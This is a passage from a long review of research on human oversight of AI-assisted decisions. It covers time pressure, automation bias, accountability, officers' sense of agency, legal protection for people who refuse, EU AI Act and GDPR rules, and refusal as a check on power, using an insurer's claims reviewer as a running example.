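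In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian cadets and officers faced this kind of conflict. An attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops. They attacked in 60 per cent of these cases, compared with 96 per cent when enemies were present and an attack put no civilians at risk. They evidently took the competing harms into account, but the harms differed between the cases, so the result is little help in deciding how to present them. A proper test would give everyone the same facts, side by side for some and one after another for others. There is reason to expect a difference, because Tossell's cadets changed their answers as the advice moved from total deaths to civilian deaths.

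A screen that presents both sides of a decision won't help much if the employer rewards only one of them. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates, which gives the manager a reason to overlook unfairness. A reviewer whose bonus depends on savings has a similar reason to overlook harm.

### Saying what the system should do

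One remedy is to require the people who set an AI system's goal to give it explicit instructions. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated far less when they had to write rules than when they could turn a dial towards profit. An insurer could require its managers to write "recommend denial only if the patient can live safely at home" instead of setting a 17-day target.

The ghost game of Didion and colleagues suggests that people are also more likely to see themselves as the cause when they give specific instructions. But the game's vague instruction, pressing the space bar, let the computer move the ghost at random. An AI that pursues a vague goal doesn't act at random, so a manager who asks for shorter stays has done more to cause the denials than a player who pressed the space bar did to cause the ghost's movement. The ghost also hurt nobody. Players had no immediate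 feeling of agency over its movement with either kind of instruction, so Didion and colleagues recommend that systems prompt people to reflect on their responsibility. The insurer's software could show the manager ten denials that would follow from a new target and ask for approval of each.

The reviewer should also see the instruction. If her screen showed both the rule about living safely at home and the information about the patient's stairs, she could tell that the recommendation broke the rule.

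### Enough time

Participants in Salatino's experiment had either 15 or 4 seconds to make each decision, with or without an AI's recommendation. After seeing a picture of the outcome, they rated their responsibility from −100 to 100.

| Condition | Average responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |
| 15 seconds, competing harms | 73.8 |
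| 4 seconds, competing harms | 70.3 |

Both the AI and the shorter time limit lowered felt responsibility, and the time limit mattered more when harms conflicted. Both effects were small on the 200-point scale, but the AI's was more than twice as large. Participants saw the outcome before rating their responsibility, so some may also have given lower ratings to distance themselves from a bad result.

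Salatino and colleagues expected that people in a hurry would rely more on the AI and decide differently as a result. The only effect they report on the share of attacks is that of the type of situation, and they don't say how often participants followed the recommendation. The experiment therefore links time pressure to how responsible participants felt, but not to overtrust or more harm.

Two studies that measured performance give better evidence on overtrust. Rieger and Manzey gave luggage screeners 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray image. With less time, the screeners did worse whether or not they had a decision aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's mistakes. Tatasciore and Loft found that people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

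The relaxed time limit in Salatino's experiment was shorter than the roughly 20 seconds that one Israeli officer who used Lavender reported spending on each target. Nobody has compared decisions made in seconds with decisions made after the hour that an analyst might need to check a name. Extra time helps only if the operator can use it to get more information. The reviewer would need permission to ring the clinic and fewer files to clear, or she would spend the extra minutes looking at the same summary.

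### Testing the whole design

Several of these changes work against one another. Richer descriptions take longer to read, and writing down reasons takes time the reviewer needs for checking. An organisation therefore has to test the finished design on its own staff.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to test human oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training on overtrust. This is cheap, but it doesn't establish that anyone will press the button when they should. In an empirical test, staff oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice and correct its errors. Such tests are expensive, and their results may not apply to another workplace or hold after the next software update. Langer and colleagues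 suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear. For decisions that can kill or injure people, the experiment should probably come first, since a system that gives operators only a token choice could satisfy every item on the list.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They point out that some problems can't be seen in a single decision. A reviewer may find each denial reasonable and never learn that the model recommends sending home nearly everyone who lives alone. Someone else has to examine many decisions at once and have the authority to change the model.

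To test the reviewer's own decisions, the insurer could mix invented files into her work, some with wrong denials and some with right ones, so that no patient is harmed. It should record how many of each she overrides and how responsible she feels. The insurer would need about 93 wrong denials under each design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the share caught from 50 to 70 per cent, and more if the same few reviewers judge them all. If the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, about 1,860 ordinary files would contain 93 wrong denials, but the insurer wouldn't know which files those were.

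## Rules, accountability and the right to refuse

An insurer that mixes invented files into its reviewers' work can also tell them in advance that someone will ask about their decisions. This costs little and needs no new screen. Reviewers who expect questions may think harder, but may also work out what the questioner wants to hear. Researchers have found both reactions.

### Expecting to explain a decision

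Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, defines accountability as readiness to explain one's conduct to others. Responsibility is an obligation that exists beforehand. The claims reviewer may be responsible for checking every file but accountable to nobody if no one ever asks her about a denial.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how people behave with an automated aid when they do not expect to be questioned. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. On six other occasions the aid failed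 to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

These students underestimated the aid. Its instructions were right 94 per cent of the time, but on average the students guessed 82 per cent. They may have found it easier to follow an instruction than to look at the gauges while steering. If so, they needed a reason to check the gauges, and lowering their opinion of the aid further would have done little.

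In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

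Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a flight simulator, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter holding them accountable changes little. Careful people may also both feel more accountable and make fewer mistakes, in which case the feeling itself may not help.

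Accountability can also lead people to cooperate more with a machine. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, had 40 people play a simulation with an AI agent. Those who expected an interview about their strategy shared more resources with it. But in a thesis describing the same design, Wilkins reports that the researchers told the other half that they were not collecting data, so the two groups may have differed in how seriously they took the game. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long such effects last, and a reviewer who explains one denial in her first week may no longer expect questions by her third month.

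### Answering for reasons or for results

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) give the legal example of a business decision that counts as bad because it was made without due care, even if it makes money. They suggest that people who expect to justify their reasoning pay more attention to the problem, whereas accountability for outcomes has mostly had harmful side effects.

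The result of a single denial is a poor guide to how carefully it was made, because results depend partly on luck. Suppose a careful check reduces the chance that a denial harms the patient from 20 to 5 per cent. On average, one in 20 careful denials will go badly, and 16 in 20 careless ones will go well. An insurer that held reviewers accountable for outcomes would blame them for the one careful denial and approve of the 16 careless ones. It would also have to find out what happened to the patients. If it counted only savings, it would reward reviewers simply for denying care.

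Asking for reasons also has limits. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability helped people analyse facts one at a time. This improved their judgments on simple tasks but not on complex ones, where the meaning of one fact depends on the others. Some of the reviewer's files are complex in this way. Living alone may matter a great deal for a patient who can't climb his stairs but hardly at all for one who can walk.

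A reviewer asked to explain her decision may also say that she followed the recommendation. That answer describes only a process, and if her employer accepts it as adequate, she will learn to shift responsibility onto the machine. The interviewer should therefore ask what she found in the file.

According to *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who must justify their decisions shift towards the questioner's view when they know it, and may rationalise decisions they have already made. When they don't know the questioner's view, they think more carefully. *Do the Right Thing* describes a related problem in advertising agencies, where managers who must justify their choices may cling to their own department's preferred way of making decisions.

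The reviewer knows what a manager with a 17-day target wants to hear. She would have more reason to think for herself if she answered to a panel that included doctors and a patient representative and that asked about approvals as often as denials. Her pay would have to give her the same incentive. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that overreliance on AI comes partly from incentives that organisations build into the work, not only from the individual.

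### Training and rank

Armies have long tried to train officers to take responsibility. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared soldiers and civilians who could give a partner real, painful shocks for money, either by choice or on orders. A tone followed each key press, and the researchers used intentional binding to measure the sense of agency.

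In the first study, of 77 men, civilian students had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed. First-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy showed no such difference, because their sense of agency was weak even when they chose freely. It made no difference whether an officer in uniform or a civilian gave the orders.

The second study compared 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training. The senior cadets resembled the civilians. When choosing freely, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency than the privates, who had served for a similar time. Caspar and her co-authors suggest that training officers to be accountable may reverse the effect of learning to follow orders.

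However, the three groups did not differ significantly on this measure under orders. If a reviewer treats "deny" as an order, the study gives little reason to expect that training would strengthen her sense of agency. The senior cadets showed a stronger early brain response to the tone than the other groups, even under orders, and the researchers interpret this as closer processing of an action's outcome. But the tone followed every key press, with or without a shock, so the response does not show that the senior cadets cared more about the victim.

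The researchers also compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through training. Cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which makes it less likely that dropout by cadets with a weak sense of agency explains the difference between the groups. But senior cadets and privates differ in education and daily work. Almost nobody disobeyed, so the study can't show whether a stronger sense of agency helps anyone refuse.

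A brain-imaging study by Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) gives less reason to think that military life makes much difference. Participants gave mild shocks or commanded someone else to give them, and in both roles their sense of agency fell when they followed orders. After statistical correction, the study found no difference between officer cadets and civilians. It may have missed small differences, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from a course on responsibility.

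Accepting responsibility does not make a decision correct. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told his commander at once that it was "my decision and my responsibility". In terms of the rule B > r(1 − p)H, he took full responsibility (r = 1), but his confidence that he was right (p) was too high because all his sources agreed. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting it make such decisions in close combat.

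### Backing for people who refuse

An operator who feels responsible and sees the harm may still be afraid to act on it. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* summarises a survey in which 110 employees described a time when a supervisor asked them to do something unethical, such as forging patient records to inflate a bill. About a third complied, a third refused and a third partly complied. One teacher, asked to pass a student so that he could play sports, offered to let him make up the missing work.

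Employees weighed the risk that their supervisor would punish them for refusing against the risk that higher management would dismiss them for complying. Those who knew that higher management would support them felt able to refuse. This is plausible, but they were recalling their own behaviour, and someone who refused may remember more support than there was. The claims reviewer also faces a difficulty that most of these employees did not, because she has only a recommendation, while they had received a request they could recognise as wrong.

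Some people don't expect refusal to become easier as AI takes over management. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), managers and workers discussed AI agents that stand in for a manager. Some in both groups expected companies to replace workers who openly refused. One worker predicted that a formal veto would become part of office politics, with workers trying to exploit it and managers trying to control it.

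Older institutions gave the power to refuse to people whom the powerful could not easily punish. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives juries and the tribunes of ancient Rome as examples. The tribunes could block the acts of other officials, and Romans regarded anyone who harmed a tribune as an outlaw. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes legal protection for institutions that veto the transfer or deployment of AI when they see a credible risk of misuse.

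An insurer could do something similar on a small scale. A reviewer's objection would suspend the denial until a doctor outside the cost-saving programme had examined it, and her manager would have no say in the outcome or in whether she was penalised for objecting. Otherwise a colleague could approve the same denial the next morning, and she would have taken a risk without stopping it.

### What European law requires

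The European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both give people a role in automated decisions, but they address different mechanisms.

| Rule | What it requires | What it could counter | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system that people can understand, override and stop | Overtrust | An operator who knows the risks but feels detached |
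| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training and authority | Displacement of responsibility | Bonuses and workloads that reward approval |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by automation alone, with some exceptions | Diffusion of responsibility | A person who adds only a click |

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU AI Act binds the providers who develop a system, while Article 26 binds the organisations that use it. Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until then, only contracts can settle whether a person can actually take over from the system.

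Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This may help reviewers who trust the AI too much, but not those who feel detached from the decision, and the article does not cover moral disengagement or anything like it. Awareness may not be enough to prevent overtrust either. The students in Skitka's study knew that their automated aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made when using AI.

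Organisations therefore need evidence of what overseers do. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for employers, including whether overseers see several possible outputs instead of one prediction and whether more than one person examines each case. Using more than one person could backfire if each relies on the other. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording how often staff reject outputs, why, and how long they take, but warns that a high rejection rate isn't necessarily good. A low number of appeals doesn't prove that people are satisfied either, since they may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences.

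Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise neither company would have to answer properly for the decision. The software firm in the insurer's chain has the same excuse, that its model only predicts recovery times, and the ruling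 makes it much weaker in Europe.

It is less clear how the ruling applies when an employee reviews each score. One way to test whether reviewers draw strongly on the model's recommendation is to give similar reviewers the same file with different recommendations and see whether their decisions change to match. This is a better test than how often the employee agrees with the model. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, a careful, independent reviewer would also agree with it about 95 per cent of the time.

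*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 seems to. Read naturally, Article 22 requires a person in every decision, but someone who can monitor the system and intervene effectively may prevent more harm than someone who approves each case with little thought. For the insurer, this could mean having one doctor spend an hour on each of a few doubtful files instead of having a reviewer click through forty.

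The AI Act would have covered few of the real cases discussed earlier. It excludes military systems, and the people affected in the UnitedHealth and Robodebt cases lived outside Europe. The Act lists deciding eligibility for public benefits and pricing health insurance as high-risk uses, but does not clearly include a private insurer's decision on a claim.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that oversight rules also place liability on the front-line human, whom some legal scholars call a "liability sponge". This idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Making the reviewer legally answerable might raise her r, but would not give her the patient's medical history or more time.

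### Human judgement in war

Military rules put more weight on human responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the main ones. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, act proportionately and take feasible precautions in every attack. Principles adopted in United Nations talks state that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. United States policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

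Under these principles, displacement of responsibility is not a legal excuse, but an officer may still feel that the machine decided. Lavender and Maven recommended targets that people then approved, so an officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds might satisfy a rule that only requires human judgement.

The duty to take feasible precautions is more useful, because it concerns what the officer knows. Looking at a recent picture of the site in Minab would have corrected his p, and thinking about who was in the building would have raised his H. But what is feasible depends on staff and time, which commanders control.

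*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a more demanding standard with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. "Tracing" requires that someone can connect the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. The paper gives the example of an Indian ration shop where the national identity system, Aadhaar, denied someone food. The constitution protects access to food, but no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the denial. An officer's signature on a strike would help with tracing only if he understood how the system had come to recommend the target.

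Governments have not agreed on such a standard for weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), they decided in Geneva in November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to draft a text but left open whether it will be binding. Rules limited to autonomous weapons would also leave out systems that only advise, even though those are the systems with an operator who might disengage.

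### When human oversight protects the system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for it and found that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, and vendors and agencies can shift blame to the person in charge of checking. Article 22 of the GDPR may even encourage this, because an agency can escape its limits on fully automated decisions by adding a superficial human review.

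Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Human review can still catch some errors. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained people could spot some false matches made by face recognition software. They caught fewer when the software used a stricter security setting, presumably because the remaining false matches looked more alike. This supports the part of Green's proposal that requires each agency to test whether people can catch its own system's errors, since that ability varies by system. It also means that a more accurate system may need better reviewers.

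Defenders of the AI Act can point out that Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, which goes beyond many of the policies Green criticised. Whether this meets his criticism depends on how regulators enforce it. If they accept a completed checklist as proof of effective oversight, the article will give bad systems the same false legitimacy that he criticised in those policies.

Robodebt offers evidence for both sides. The officers who investigated mismatches by hand evidently mattered, since the unlawful debts followed their removal. But Colleen Taylor's warnings did not stop the scheme. A public review might have stopped it by revealing the lawyers' advice, though the ministers and officials who kept that advice out of a cabinet proposal might have kept it out of a public proposal too. Green's proposal needs an independent body that can demand documents, and it is hard to apply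 to armies, which keep their targeting methods secret.

### Operators who believe in the cause

Most of these rules assume that an operator who feels responsible will hesitate. If the theory of engaged followership is right, a committed reviewer may not hesitate, because she can accept responsibility for each denial and be proud of it.

Suppose she values the savings for other members at 15 units, on top of the 10 she gains by avoiding an override, so B is 25. If the expected harm is 20, she weighs it at 16 when r is 0.8 and at 20 when r is 1. Both are below 25, so she complies either way, and reminding her that the decision is hers doesn't change what she does. If she learned that the savings go to shareholders instead of members, B would fall to 10 and she would refuse even at r = 0.8.

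An operator who is loyal to the organisation is influenced more by its stated goals than by a warning about responsibility. If an insurer celebrates short patient stays, its reviewers will look for them. Measuring how well patients manage at home would give a loyal reviewer a reason to override the model. Making her accountable to a manager who shares her enthusiasm could make things worse, because she would move further towards his view.

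Dissent should help most when it comes from people the operator sees as being on her side. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when peers refused to continue, although the participants were strangers to one another. A nurse who wants the insurer to succeed and says that a denial betrays the insurer's purpose may persuade a committed colleague where an outside critic would not. No experiment described here has tested this with operators of AI systems.

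It would be premature to stop telling people that they are responsible, because in Caspar's experiments with real shocks, how responsible people felt predicted refusal better than how strongly they identified with the experimenter. An organisation that doesn't know whether responsibility or identification matters more to its reviewers could address both, and protecting people who object makes sense in either case.

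### Refusal as a check on power

The power to refuse also matters to people who never deal with an insurer. In August 1991, during an attempted coup in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more generally that governments rely on police, soldiers and intelligence officers, who can overthrow a government or decline to defend it. A government therefore can't antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. If AI systems take over much of their work, governments will depend less on their consent.

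An AI system that keeps human operators preserves some of the check that refusal provides, but fewer people may take part in each decision. Suppose a policy needs 1,000 officials, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and telling the public why. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.9 per cent. If an AI system lets 10 officials do the same work, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent.

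Real officials influence one another, so one refusal may prompt many more, or fear may silence everyone. Each of the 10 also handles a tenth of the work, so losing one should disrupt the policy more than losing one of 1,000. But if approving a case takes 20 seconds, the other nine can probably cover for a colleague who leaves.

The remaining officials may also know too little to refuse. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares people who approve AI drafts with the emperors of Ming China. Secretaries drafted replies to the documents sent to the emperor, who could approve a draft or write his own. He received too many documents to write his own replies often, so much of the real power passed to the secretaries. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes the danger of "moral deskilling", in which people lose the skill and confidence to make moral decisions because systems keep making them.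 A soldier has a duty to disobey a clearly illegal order, but a request such as "Approve item 212" doesn't show whether the action is legal.

People's refusal to carry out harmful decisions has never been a dependable check. Most participants in the standard version of Milgram's experiment obeyed to the end, and Robodebt continued for four years although some of its staff objected. Refusal can also serve injustice, as when officials in the American South resisted court orders to desegregate schools. The argument for preserving the ability to refuse is that large abuses have usually needed many people's cooperation, and rulers would have to persuade fewer people if they needed less help.

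*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit human disobedience. Much may depend on this, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov showed in 1983. When a warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way, he correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He found it odd that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. A system could leave room for a decision like his by requiring the operator's approval, giving the operator a second source of information that doesn't come from the AI, and treating silence as a refusal.
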